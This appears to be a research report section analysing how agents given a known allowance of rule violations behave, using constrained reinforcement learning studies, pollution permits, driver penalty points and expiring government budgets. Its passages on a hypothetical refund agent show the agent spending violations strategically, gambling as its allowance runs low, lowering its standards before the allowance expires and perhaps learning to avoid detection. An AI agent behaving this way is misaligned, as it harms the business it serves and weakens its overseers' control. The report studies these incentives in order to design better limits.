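State augmentation makes it easy to change the allowance after training, because the allowance is just the balance at the start of a run. Sootla and colleagues trained double pendulum controllers with an allowance of 60 and tested them with 40 and 80. The controllers performed about as well as those trained for these allowances, apart from some runs that broke the limit. Controllers trained with random allowances between 5 and 100 kept to the new limits more reliably.

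Moghimi and Ávila Pires did the same with four allowances. On CarGoal1, one set of trained agents gave these results:

| Allowance | Average cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 26.2 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 30.1 |
| 15 | 6.4 | 32.2 |
| 25 | 11.0 | 33.3 |

Agents commit more violations when their allowance is larger but stay well below the limit, except at zero, where they had a few accidents. The shadow price, meaning the reward gained per extra unit of allowance, also falls. The first 5 units brought 3.9 points, or about 0.8 each, while the last 10 brought 1.1 points, or about 0.1 each. On all 16 navigation tasks, average violations rose when the allowance went from 5 to 15 and again from 15 to 25. At 25, agents used 20% to 69% of their allowance.

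The pattern is strong enough that Sootla and colleagues adjust the allowance during training to limit safety costs. They noticed that smaller allowances usually led to smaller bursts of safety cost while an agent was still learning. Their method, Simmer, therefore starts with a strict allowance and gradually raises it towards the real one. If costs go well above the current allowance, Simmer lowers it again.

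A smaller allowance doesn't guarantee that agents stay within it, however. Moghimi and Ávila Pires used PPO to train Sauté agents from scratch with allowances of 5 and 25. The agents could see their balance and faced a large penalty for exceeding it. The smaller allowance reduced average cost on all 22 tasks, but agents trained with it met the limit of 5 on five of the six speed-limit tasks and none of the 16 navigation tasks, where their average costs ranged from about 6 to 18.

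### When the task is new as well

The agents described so far faced new allowances on familiar tasks, whereas Moeini and colleagues changed both the allowance and the task. Their agents do *in-context reinforcement learning*, in which the network's weights stay fixed after training and the agent adapts to an unfamiliar task by reading a record of its earlier attempts. This is closer to how a language model uses its context, although the record consists of simulated actions and outcomes rather than text.

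In one of Moeini and colleagues' tasks, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid. It knows its own position but can't see the goal or the obstacles, and stepping on an obstacle takes 1 off its balance. The goal and obstacles were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edges in the tests. The researchers set 100 different allowances between 1 and 10, and reset the balance at the start of each episode. They ran similar tests with simulated robots that had to find a hidden goal or keep to an unfamiliar speed limit.

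The agent's total reward rose with the allowance in every environment. Nearly all episodes stayed within the allowance, and the highest cost in any one episode stayed close to it. That maximum, taken over many episodes, doesn't show that the agent usually used its full allowance. Average cost fell as the agent gained experience, even though each episode brought a fresh allowance. This is probably because hitting obstacles showed the agent where they were, which became less useful as it learned the layout.

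Rival methods in the same tests also received an allowance, but did not respond to it in this way. One, *algorithm distillation*, trains a network to imitate the learning histories of another algorithm. In the dark grid, its total reward tended to fall as its allowance rose, though the test raised its target reward at the same time. Two other methods, which update their weights on each new task, performed about the same whatever the allowance.

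The difference probably comes from how the allowance was used in training. Moeini and colleagues drew a new allowance for each training task and penalised cost only in episodes where it exceeded the allowance. Their agent could therefore learn that the same behavior was penalised with an allowance of 2 but not with an allowance of 10. The distilled network learned from the histories of an algorithm that was not designed to vary its behavior with the allowance.

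Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, try to fix this by giving the network a better teacher to imitate. They designed the teacher to search more widely for the goal when more of its allowance remains. On speed-limit tasks, it runs at the fastest speed its remaining allowance permits. A network that learns from this teacher to spend its allowance is therefore copying behavior they designed.

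The experiments also compared two sets of demonstrations, one in which the teacher always started with the largest allowance and one in which its starting allowance varied. The varied set led to higher reward and lower cost in two of the five environments, the dark grid and one of the speed-limit tasks.

Even with this teacher, Kwon and colleagues supplemented the balance with a Lagrangian penalty, λ, which they updated after each test episode instead of during training. A higher λ makes the agent less likely to take actions with a high predicted cost. The penalty lowered average cost in all five environments and the agent's final reward in four of them. Since λ starts at zero and rises only after an episode over the limit, the networks had presumably exceeded their allowances at least some of the time.

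### What researchers reward

The researchers wanted agents that use their allowance well, so none of these experiments is a neutral test of what happens when an agent sees its balance. Moeini and colleagues state as an aim that "a larger cost budget should allow more aggressive behavior". On the benchmark that Moghimi and Ávila Pires use, the best agent is the one that earns the most reward while keeping its average cost below 25.

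In Moghimi and Ávila Pires's experiments, agents that practised with many allowances committed more violations than those that practised with one on all 16 navigation tasks, and nearly four times as many on CarGoal1. Moghimi and Ávila Pires still prefer the agents that practised with many allowances, because they matched or exceeded the others' reward and stayed within the limit. Methods that leave a useful allowance unspent tend to lose such comparisons, so published agents are likely to be better at spending than typical agents.

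Moghimi and Ávila Pires, however, count it as a strength that their agents with separate allowances don't spend "unusable budget" when the task allows it. Their agents on Ant and Walker2d did badly by that standard.

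## Why agents hold some allowance back, and what happens as it runs out

An agent that can't control its violations exactly has to aim below any limit it is penalized for exceeding. The gap between its target and the limit is its *safety margin*. An agent that can see its remaining allowance needs a smaller margin, so it has a reason to use more of the allowance even if having some left doesn't itself make it more likely to commit violations.

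### How large a margin pays

Suppose an agent chooses an average cost, m. Its actual cost varies around m on a bell curve (a normal distribution) with standard deviation σ. Each unit of cost earns g points, and exceeding the allowance, d, costs a flat K points. The agent's expected payoff is

g × m − K × P(total cost > d)

Raising m earns more reward but makes an overshoot more likely. At the best m, the two effects cancel:

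g = K / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−(d − m)² / (2σ²))

The right-hand side is K times the height of the bell curve at the limit. Solving for the margin gives

d − m = σ√(2 ln(K / (gσ√(2π))))

With an allowance of 25 and a gain of 1 point per unit of cost, the formula gives these results:

| Noise (σ) | Penalty (K) | Best margin | Average cost | Chance of going over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4.9 | 20.1 | 0.7% |
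| 1 | 100 | 2.7 | 22.3 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 6.5 | 18.5 | 0.06% |

Halving the noise nearly halves the margin. Making the penalty ten times larger widens the margin by only a third, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the penalty.

The formula works only if K is greater than gσ√(2π), which is about 5 points when σ is 2. With a smaller penalty, the extra risk never outweighs the extra reward, and the agent has no reason to stop near the limit. The formula also assumes that the agent can't gain by ignoring the limit. The penalty is 100 for any overshoot, so an agent that can commit more than about 120 profitable violations would do better to accept the penalty and keep committing them.

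### Seeing the balance works like less noise

Suppose the noise, with a standard deviation of 2, comes from small, independent mishaps spread evenly over a week. An agent that never sees its balance has to guard against all of them. If it sees its balance three quarters of the way through the week, it can plan fewer violations if it has been unlucky and more if it has been lucky, so it only has to guard against mishaps in the last quarter. Those contribute a quarter of the variance, so the standard deviation falls by half, from 2 to 1.

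The first two rows of the table therefore describe the same agent, first without and then with access to its balance. Seeing the balance raises its average allowance use from 80% to 89% and more than halves its chance of exceeding the allowance. The double pendulum controller that acted cautiously when it couldn't see its balance fits this account, as do the agents that stayed well below 25 under an excess-cost limit.

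This benefit depends on an agent being able to change its plans. If most of the refund agent's violations are mistakes, it may have few planned ones left to cancel by Thursday.

### Factories that pollute far below their permits

US factories that discharge waste into rivers need permits that limit how much they release. They know their limits and report their own discharges every month. *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) studied 251 large pulp and paper mills between 1990 and 2004. On average, the mills released 38% of the organic waste their permits allowed (measured by the oxygen it uses up) and 31% of the solids. Only about 1% broke a limit in a typical month.

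These mills can exceed their limits by accident, because the microbes that treat the waste are sensitive to temperature, acidity and light, and much of the equipment stands outdoors. About half of the organic waste violations came from mills that typically released less than half of what they were allowed.

If the mills are keeping a safety margin, they should widen it when they expect a larger penalty. In the year after a state fined one mill, other mills in that state did reduce their discharges, by 6% for organic waste and 8% for solids. Mills already far below their limits also cut their discharges. In an earlier paper, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two thirds over the following year. The margin formula predicts both the small fall in average discharges and the large fall in violations. In the table above, the tenfold penalty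 lowers average cost by 8% and the chance of going over by more than 90%.

Variable discharges should matter too, because they raise a mill's risk of an accidental violation. Shimshack and Ward found that mills at greater risk for this reason responded more strongly to fines on other mills in their discharges of organic waste, but not of solids. They suggest that mills reduced solids partly as a side effect of reducing organic waste, because the same treatment removes both.

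Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006), in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, studied a wider range of plants. Those with more variable discharges had lower median discharges, as the formula predicts, but plants still polluted less than a safety margin would require. In an earlier progress report, EPA's *Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution* (2001), Horowitz estimated that plants with no randomness in their discharges would still use only about 60% of their permits. Most of the plants in that report treated wastewater, and their discharges were often around 6 milligrams per litre, against a usual limit of 30.

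So about 40% of the allowance would go unused even without accidents to guard against. Horowitz attributes this mainly to pressure from local communities, and perhaps to managers who can't tell how clean their plants are when the readings fluctuate. Shimshack and Ward cite an earlier study of paper mills that rejected a simpler explanation, that polluting more saves the plants nothing and their allowance therefore has a shadow price of zero.

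Horowitz also predicts what would happen if the limit changed:

- A daily limit would probably reduce pollution and an annual one would probably increase it, because averages over longer periods vary less and need a smaller margin.
- If plants could sell unused permits and buy extra ones after a bad month, they could pollute at exactly their permitted level on average. Trading would in effect turn a limit on each plant into a limit on the average, and the margin would disappear.

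Since every plant's operator knows its limit, these studies can't show the effect of disclosing the limit. They do show that an agent can know its allowance for years, profit from using it and still leave most of it unused.

### Penalty points for drivers

Penalty points are probably the closest everyday equivalent of a known violation allowance. In Quebec, each traffic conviction adds points to a driver's record, and the points expire after two years. Drivers lose their licence if they reach 15 points (12 before 1990).

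Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues (2011), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, first work out how a rational driver would respond to the threat of losing the licence. One more conviction matters little to a driver with a clean record, who would need about five others before losing it, but much more to a driver who is one or two convictions away. Drivers should therefore become more careful as their points add up.

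It is hard to test whether drivers take more care as they approach the point limit, because those with many points also tend to be worse drivers. Pinquet and colleagues followed about 40,000 drivers and estimated their risk of a new violation between 1985 and 1992. The risk rose up to seven points, at which drivers were 2.65 times as likely to commit a violation as similar drivers with none. It then fell, and at nine points it was 19% lower than at seven. Since drivers with nine points are probably worse drivers to begin with, the true effect of approaching the limit is likely larger than 19%.

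Chandler (2012), in *Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety*, found a cleaner comparison in Quebec's later records, which cover almost 3 million drivers. Take two drivers who both have 10 points. One was convicted of a three-point offence exactly two years ago, so those points expire this month, while the other keeps all 10. Chandler compared how many drivers in each position committed a violation in the next two months:

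| Points at the start | Violations if no points expire | Violations if three points expire |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | 12.2% |
| 14 | 5.9% | 10.7% |

In Quebec, drivers near the limit committed 50% to 80% more violations after some of their points expired, which gave them back some allowance. The province sends no letter when points expire, so these drivers seem to have been keeping track themselves.

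Awkwardly, drivers whose points were about to expire also committed more violations, by a similar amount, in the two months *before* the expiry. Chandler explains that they knew the points would soon expire and that the limit is less strict than it looks. Points count from the date of conviction, and drivers facing suspension took three to four months longer to be convicted. But the same result would appear if the two groups of drivers had differed all along. Against this, Chandler found no increase for drivers with fewer than nine points, and there is no obvious reason why the groups should differ only near the limit.

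Norway has a tighter system, in which most offences carry three points and eight points within three years lead to a six-month suspension. Sagberg, Ingebrigtsen and Sundfør (2016), in *Prikker i førerkort ved trafikkovertredelser*, an evaluation for the Norwegian transport ministry, followed drivers who had been free of points for three years, counting each driver's points in one year and any new ones in the next. *Effects of a penalty point system on traffic violations* (2018) reports the same kind of analysis. New points peaked among drivers who already had four and fell among those with more, whose next offence could lead to suspension.

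Norwegian drivers with six or more points were still more likely to get new ones than drivers with none. But among new drivers, who receive double points for their first two years, those with more than four points were less likely to offend than those with none. In this group, the fear of losing a licence seems to have outweighed any difference in driving style.

### How long the caution lasts

Denmark introduced penalty points later than Quebec, so researchers could compare drivers before and after. Abay (2018) found in *How Effective Are Non-Monetary Instruments for Safe Driving?* that drivers with at least one point reduced their offences by 9% to 34%, with larger reductions among those with more points. But Abay and Kahsay (2018) found in *Long-term effects of alternative deterrence policies* that these effects faded after two years, while conditional licence suspension, a harsher punishment,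 had a lasting effect. Drivers improved mainly on the type of offence they had been punished for.

Other countries have had similar experiences. *How effective are demerit point systems and progressive penalty systems*, a page by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, cites a meta-analysis of 24 studies. Crashes, deaths and injuries fell by 15% to 20% after a points system began, but the reduction was no longer evident after a year and a half. SWOV links short-lived effects to a low chance of getting caught.

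In Quebec, however, drivers near the limit were still responding in 2010, 32 years after the system began. Perhaps most drivers relax once they learn they are unlikely to lose their licence, while those close to losing it have good reason to stay careful.

It is less clear that careful drivers are safer. Pinquet and colleagues found weaker evidence of an effect on accidents, and accident risk kept rising until 10 points. They suggest that some drivers may have just watched more carefully for radar. An agent running out of allowance could likewise get better at avoiding detection instead of breaking fewer rules.

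### Drivers with plenty left

Even if drivers are careful when little allowance remains, the evidence doesn't suggest that they are careless when plenty remains. Chandler found that drivers with three to eight points did not commit more violations after three points expired. In several of these groups they committed slightly fewer, which Chandler attributes to imperfect data.

One reason may be that most drivers have no use for more allowance. At the rates Pinquet and colleagues report, the average driver collected less than one point every two years and would hardly notice if the limit rose from 15 to 30.

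Another reason may be that drivers with few points don't know their balance. In the Norwegian survey, most drivers knew which offences carried points, but few knew how many. Quebec writes to drivers when they reach about seven points, close to where their behavior starts to change, and Norway sends its warning letter at four, where new points peak. So the studies can't fully separate the effect of being near the limit from the effect of being told about it.

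A reform in Quebec also suggests that people can't respond to a limit they don't understand. From December 1992, insurance premiums rose in steps with a driver's points. Pinquet and colleagues calculated that, just before a premium was due, another offence would add about $48 on average for a driver with two points but only about $3 for a driver with four. Violations fell by about 15% after the reform (there was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed). But the researchers found no sign that drivers were more careful at the points totals where another offence cost more, and they suspect drivers didn't know the details.

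Unlike these drivers, an agent that reads "3 left" at every step always knows its balance. Its first five violations may also carry no penalty, whereas drivers in Quebec paid an average fine of $130 for each offence. Drivers with plenty of points left are therefore weak evidence about how such an agent would behave. Drivers close to the limit are better evidence, since they often know how many points they have left, and they committed more violations after getting part of their allowance back.

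### When a low balance leads to gambling

When its balance is low, a rational agent may become more cautious or take larger risks. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows the second response in a *survival bandit*, a model in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain payoffs and has to stop if its balance reaches zero.

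The balance in this model is a resource budget, such as money, that grows with gains and shrinks with losses. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over a fixed number of rounds, but it can't lose more than it has. If its balance is 10, a loss of 100 counts as a loss of only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this *limited liability*, after the rule that protects a company's owners from its debts.

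Their example is an AI assistant whose balance is a user's patience. The user leaves when it runs out. Suppose the balance is 10 and one round remains:

| Answer | Possible effects | True average | Average the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the agent prefers the very detailed one because it treats a loss of 100 and a loss of 20 as equally bad.

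With more rounds to come, the agent also has to consider what it would miss if it were forced to stop. In general, the value of holding balance b at round t is

v_t(b) = E[max(−b, reward)] + Σ P(b′) × v_{t+1}(b′)

where the sum covers every positive balance, b′, that the agent might hold after this round. The first term encourages gambling, since it cuts off large losses. The second encourages caution, since the agent has to survive to collect it.

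Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove conditions under which each term determines the agent's choice. When the balance is low and the end is near, the agent picks the action with the best possible gains and disregards how bad the losses could be. When the balance is low but many rounds remain, it picks the action most likely to keep it going. In that case, the assistant repeatedly asks for more detail, slowly rebuilding the user's patience. When the balance is large enough, the agent chooses the action that is best on average.

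This fits the drivers' behaviour. Someone with 14 points usually expects to drive for years, so having little allowance left makes them careful. They also bear the loss of their licence themselves. The model predicts gambling when the agent has little future left to protect, or when someone else bears the part of a loss that the agent doesn't count.

### Two coins and five language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested language models on a small version of the problem. Each model started with $1 and chose between two coins each round. A silver coin always paid $1. A gold coin won or lost $10 with equal chance, and running out of money ended the game. The gold coin's average payoff is zero for someone who has to cover the full loss.

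Over three rounds, however, a player with $1 should start with gold. With the best play afterwards, the player ends with about $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 after starting with silver. Over ten rounds, silver is the better start, because a player who went broke early would miss too many later rounds.

The three models built for step-by-step reasoning (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the three-round game. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason at length before answering, chose silver. When the researchers told the reasoning models to answer quickly, they switched to silver too. All five chose silver in the ten-round game.

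So the models that could work out the advantage of limited liability used it. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result. It is also limited as evidence about violations, because the prompt told the models that they were rational players who wanted to maximise expected returns, nobody was harmed if they lost, and no rule forbade the gold coin. Every model also saw its balance, so the test can't show whether seeing it made a difference.

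Unlike money, a violation allowance also can't be won back with a lucky gamble, because breaking more rules never refills it. But if the consequence of going over is the same however far the agent goes, the agent still has a version of limited liability. For example, the shop reviews its refund agent whether it makes six unapproved refunds or sixty. When the agent has one violation left, a 5% risk of sixty more violations is no worse for it than a 5% risk of two more, although it is far worse for the shop.

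### Why a larger penalty may not help

Punishing the worst outcome more heavily does not fix this in the survival bandit. If the assistant's balance is 10, changing the −100 to −1,000 leaves its calculation unchanged, because it counts a loss of only 10 either way.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding the safe alternative instead. In the last round, the very detailed answer is worth 9 to the assistant and asking for more detail is worth 1, so a bonus of more than 8 for the neutral outcome would make it ask. The designer could offer the bonus only when the balance is low.

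This works only if the safe action shares no outcomes with the dangerous one. If the assistant couldn't ask for more detail, a bonus for satisfying the user would reward both the moderate and the very detailed answers, since either can satisfy the user, and it would reward the very detailed answer more often. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that in such a case, a designer who can reward only outcomes, not actions, could not guarantee that the agent avoids the worst one.

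Another option is to have the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more to lose by stopping. The horizon can need to be long, and in the assistant example the agent stopped choosing the risky answer only when the horizon grew from 100 rounds to 200. Planning that far takes more computation and may make the agent too cautious at low balances, so that it asks for more detail when the user would prefer an answer.

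Both remedies leave the limited liability in place. The operator of a violation allowance may be able to remove that limited liability by making the consequence grow with every violation past the limit, as an excess-cost limit does. Sixty unapproved refunds would then count as 55 violations over the limit instead of one failed week.

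## What happens when unused allowance expires

The shop counts unapproved refunds every Sunday evening, and on Monday the refund agent starts again with an allowance of five. Unused allowance doesn't carry over, so an agent that knows this has a reason to lower its standards as Sunday evening approaches.

### One violation and four chances to use it

Suppose an agent is allowed one violation a week and gets four chances to commit it, one after another. Each chance offers a gain between 0 and 1 point, with every value equally likely. The agent sees the gain and either takes it or loses it for good.

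At the last chance it should take whatever is on offer, since even 0.01 points is better than nothing. One chance earlier, it can expect 0.5 points from waiting, so it should turn down anything less. In general, let V(n) be the value of an unused violation with n chances still to come. With one more chance on top of those, the agent turns down any gain below V(n). It therefore waits with probability V(n) and keeps something worth V(n). Otherwise it takes a gain that averages (1 + V(n))/2. Adding the two cases gives

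V(n+1) = V(n)² + (1 − V(n)) × (1 + V(n))/2 = (1 + V(n)²)/2

Starting from V(0) = 0, the values are 0.50, 0.63, 0.70 and 0.74, which produce this behavior over the week:

| Chances left after this one | Smallest gain the agent accepts | Chance it violates now, if it hasn't already | Average gain when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 30% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 38% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.75 |
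| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |

The agent uses its violation every week. If each violation harms the shop equally, a violation at the last chance does the same harm for the smallest gain.

Across many weeks in this example, 30% of the violations happen at the first chance, 26% at the second and 22% at each of the last two. Violations don't increase near expiry because the agent has often used its violation by then. The effect of expiry is that late violations are worth little, which a manager who only counted violations per day would miss.

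If the agent can keep an unused violation for next week, where it is worth c points, then V(0) = c and the agent never accepts a gain below c. When c is 0.5, the smallest gains it accepts are 0.74, 0.70, 0.63 and 0.50, and it ends 16% of weeks with the violation unused. If nothing carried over, a charge of 0.5 points per violation would lead to the same choices.

An agent that knows it has one violation left for the week can't recognise its last chance to use it unless it also knows when the week ends.

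### The last week of September

Economists have studied the same problem with money. Many US government agencies have budgets that expire on September 30, after which they can't use what is left for new purchases. These budgets limit spending rather than violations, and that difference matters a lot later in this report. But they are by far the best-measured case of an allowance that people know will expire.

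Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on outside goods and services in the last week of the year as in an average earlier week. The last week accounted for 8.7% of spending, compared with 1.9% if spending had been spread evenly. Their data covered nearly all federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, about 14.6 million contracts worth $2.6 trillion.

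The rush was largest for purchases that can happen at almost any time, such as building repairs, office furniture and computer systems. It was small for fuel, since agencies may not use this year's money for next year's supply, and for weapons, which have longer budget periods. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that a call came at 9 pm every September 30, when the fiscal year had just ended in Washington, asking whether the office could spend anything in its remaining three hours. Small contracts signed on the last day were more common further west, but the estimate that controls for agency and type of purchase is too imprecise to confirm the pattern.

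Liebman and Mahoney tested whether the late spending was worse by looking at 686 large IT projects worth $130 billion. Each had a public rating that combined its costs, its delays and a judgement by the agency's chief information officer. *Use it or lose it* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, reports that 26% of projects begun in the last week of the fiscal year were in the two lowest of five rating groups, compared with 3% of the rest. The odds of a lower rating were at least 2.3 times as high for last-week projects.

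There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, in an earlier version of the analysis, the gap was much smaller when every project counted equally instead of in proportion to its cost, so a few large failures probably account for much of it. Second, the low ratings came from the information officers' judgements, while Liebman and Mahoney report in their appendix that last-week projects were not clearly later or further from their planned cost. The officers may have seen problems that the schedule and cost figures missed, especially since a project can reset its milestones after missing them, but they may also have remembered which projects began in a rush and marked them down for it.

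Some of the rush is visible in the contracts. In the last week, the share of spending on contracts that were open to competition but drew only one bid was 1.3 percentage points higher than usual, on a base of 20%.

### Why an agency saves and then splurges

In the stopping problem, the agent uses its violation at the first good enough chance. Government agencies can split their money, and Liebman and Mahoney's model explains why they hold so much of it until September.

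In the model, an agency doesn't know how useful money will be later in the year, and each extra dollar it spends at one time is worth less than the one before. Suppose spending x in either half of the year is worth α√x, where α is equally likely to be 0.5 (a quiet half) or 1.5 (a busy one). The agency learns α at the start of each half. Its best choice is to spend 20% of its budget in the first half if that half is quiet and 69% if it is busy, saving the rest for the second half. On average, it spends 45% in the first half and 55% in the second.

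It makes sense for an agency to save money in the first half of the budget period, because the second half might be busy. But if the second half is quiet, the agency still spends everything it has left, even on purchases that are hardly worth making. Liebman and Mahoney define waste as spending that is worth less than the money costs society, and in their model expiry makes some waste inevitable.

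They then fitted a monthly version of the model to the observed September rush and the drop in ratings, and estimated what would happen if agencies could keep unspent money. Congress could cut their budgets by 13% and still get the same value from their spending. More limited changes would bring a large part of that gain:

| Rule | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Unspent money lasts one extra month | 41% |
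| Unspent money lasts two extra months | 66% |
| Unspent money lasts four extra months | 90% |
| Budgets cover two years | 64% |
| Budgets cover three years | 90% |

One extra month helps so much because the agency has its new budget by October and can keep it as the reserve for emergencies. It can then spend the old money on ordinary needs instead of hunting for something to buy, so the rush does not simply move to October.

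These are simulations, and they depend on saving for emergencies being the true cause of the rush. The one real test comes from the Department of Justice, which since 1992 has been allowed to move some unspent money into a fund for IT and similar projects. Liebman and Mahoney compared the share of spending that fell in the last week:

| | IT projects | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
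| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

The department rushed to spend money that would expire, as everyone else did, but hardly rushed to spend money it could keep. This comparison is fairly convincing because it covers the same department under both rules. The evidence on quality is far weaker. The American Economic Association writes that the department keeps up its project quality at the end of the year, but only one of its 15 rated IT projects began in the last week. That project did have the highest rating of the 15.

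### The fear of a smaller budget next year

Managers often give a different reason for spending everything: Congress might take unspent money as a sign that they didn't need it. Economists call this a *ratchet*, where using less now means getting less later.

In the stopping problem, a ratchet, which also cancels next week's allowance if the agent leaves this week's violation unused, is worse than expiry alone. Expiry lowers the smallest gain the agent will accept to zero. If next week's allowance is worth 0.74 points to the agent, a ratchet would lead it to commit a violation at its last chance even if doing so lowered its score by 0.7 points. Such an agent might give a pointless refund just to keep its allowance.

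Eichenauer (2016), in *December fever in public finance*, reported that officials widely feared cuts for underspending but that no evidence supported this fear. Candreva (2020), in *A Critical Look at "Use or Lose"*, gives some evidence from the 2019 US defence budget. Congress cut about $1.1 billion from operations and maintenance because the accounts had been underspent in the past, and another $263 million because it expected them to be underspent again. The first cut was only about half a percent of what the military services spend on operations in a year, but it may still have worried managers of the affected programs.

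A ratchet can also make a carry-over rule useless. If Congress cuts an agency's next budget by the full amount it carries over, the agency gains nothing by saving, and Liebman and Mahoney prove that it will carry over nothing. The rule can still help if Congress only sometimes leaves the money alone. In Liebman and Mahoney's simulations, a 25% chance of keeping the money brings more than half the gain that certainty would, because even that chance is better for the agency than buying something nearly useless.

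Liebman and Mahoney also prove that, in their model, an agency should keep everything it saves, because any deduction leaves it with a reason to make some wasteful purchases. *Reducing "Dezemberfieber"*, a review of the problem in Germany, proposes that agencies keep only part of their unspent money and that the rest go to underfunded divisions. The German proposal may be more realistic, since a government that can't take any money back will struggle to correct a budget that was too large to begin with.

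### Putting it off

As Eichenauer points out, expiry and the ratchet both give agencies a reason to finish their budgets by the end of the year, but agencies could do that by spending evenly. They spend late only if something makes them hold money back. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, they hold it back because of uncertainty. Baumann (2019), in *Putting It Off for Later*, argues that officials procrastinate because finding good projects takes effort and their performance review comes at the end of the year.

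The strongest evidence for this comes from the UK, which began letting departments carry over unspent money in 1998. If expiry had caused the rush to spend in March, as the fiscal year ends, carry-over should have shrunk it. *Putting it off for later*, a plain-language account of the research, reports no visible change in the rush. The government still spends about 16% of its annual capital budget in March, almost twice the monthly average.

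In a second test, covering Northern Ireland departments from 2008 to 2013, those with less predictable needs had smaller rushes, the opposite of what saving for emergencies would produce. Saving for emergencies would also explain the amount they held back only if demand for their services were many times harder to predict than inflation or unemployment, which seems unlikely.

Liebman and Mahoney also considered procrastination. They asked whether late contracts might be worse because they came from incompetent offices that were also slow. They could identify the contracting office for only 275 projects, but among these, projects begun in the last week still scored about 0.8 points lower on a ten-point scale than others from the same office. A few incompetent offices are therefore unlikely to explain the result. The comparison doesn't rule out Baumann's version, in which everyone puts things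 off and does worse work in a hurry.

Carry-over does nothing for procrastinators, and might even let them delay longer. Baumann instead proposes a charge that rises during the year. With a 20% charge on purchases after September, a department with a budget of £120 could buy £120 of goods if it spent the money in the first half of the year, but only £100 if it waited until the second. In simulations with data from Northern Ireland, a charge of this kind raised the value of spending by more than 10%.

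*Spending Patterns with Lapsing Budgets* (Balakrishnan, Soderstrom and West, 2007) followed 31 US Army hospitals for five years. Managers held back money at the start of each year and released it as the remaining months became easier to predict. Those with larger reserves increased their spending faster, as one would expect if they were saving for emergencies rather than procrastinating.

Eichenauer studied payments by 27 rich countries to World Bank funds between 2002 and 2013. Countries end their fiscal years at different times, so she could separate the effect of a deadline from that of Christmas. Payments averaged $87 million in the last quarter of a country's fiscal year, compared with $61 million across all quarters. Her tests of whether saving or procrastination explained this year-end rush were inconclusive. Countries with more effective civil services tended to have smaller rushes,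 which suggests that some of the rush is due to bad planning. The UK, one of the largest donors, had no rush on average, and Eichenauer suspects that its carry-over rules were the reason, which is hard to reconcile with Baumann.

Saving for emergencies is probably one cause, then, but not the only one. The procrastination result may matter less for software agents. If British officials rushed because they disliked effort, the failure of carry-over in Britain is weak evidence that it would fail with the refund agent, which has no obvious dislike of effort.

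### When late spending is not extra spending

The Army hospitals also rushed to spend in September, and it seems to have done little harm. Newswise's *Study of army hospitals shows increased but not unwise end of year spending* reports that spending averaged $7.7 million in September, $5.3 million in October, $5.6 million in November, and between $6.1 million and $6.9 million in the other months. The hospitals were stocking up on drugs and supplies they would have bought anyway, and they used these up in the autumn.

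Similarly, much of the money in Eichenauer's study went into trust funds, where it doesn't expire. A government that pays into one in December has technically spent its budget, but the World Bank can wait for a good project before using the money. Eichenauer therefore doubts that the late payments are less effective, and thinks this way around the deadline helps explain why donors like trust funds.

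Candreva goes further and questions whether low ratings are a sign of waste at all. A sensible manager pays for the most important projects first, so whatever comes last will be less valuable, with or without a deadline. Candreva suggests looking at how many commitments fall through later. US defence agencies have committed 99.6% of their operating money when the year ends, but Navy data show the figure falling to about 97% over the next five years, as bills come in lower than planned and units cancel orders. By that measure, at most a few percent of the money went to things nobody ended up wanting. (It wouldn't catch a useless purchase that went through, of course.)

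The hospital figures suggest a way to check whether an expiring violation allowance leads to extra violations or only shifts them earlier. If the refund agent gives three unapproved refunds on Sunday afternoon, it might be giving Monday's early. In that case, it will give unusually few on Monday, and the two-week total won't change. If Monday's number is normal, the deadline has probably caused three extra violations.

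### Budget holders are supposed to spend

The largest difference between an agency's budget and a violation allowance is that Congress wants the agency to spend its money, while the shop would prefer that its agent use none of its allowance. According to Candreva, defence officials set expected spending rates for each account, review programs that fall behind and report to Congress on what is left over. A manager who returns money may appear not to have done the job.

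So agencies rush to spend in September partly out of obedience. These studies don't show how much of the rush would remain if Congress praised agencies for returning money. They also can't isolate the effect of knowing the balance, because every agency knows its budget and deadline. And an agent might have to overcome some reluctance before breaking a rule, which officials don't when they buy office furniture.

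Before applying the findings to an agent with a violation allowance, one should therefore check how much the two situations have in common:

- **Expiry.** The agent must lose what it doesn't use, on a date it knows.
- **A gain from each use.** A late violation must still earn the agent something. The refund agent's fifth shortcut earned it nothing, so a deadline gives it no reason to take that one.
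- **A ratchet.** The agent can lower its standards without one. But if the shop resets the allowance each month to whatever the agent used in the last one, even worthless violations can pay.

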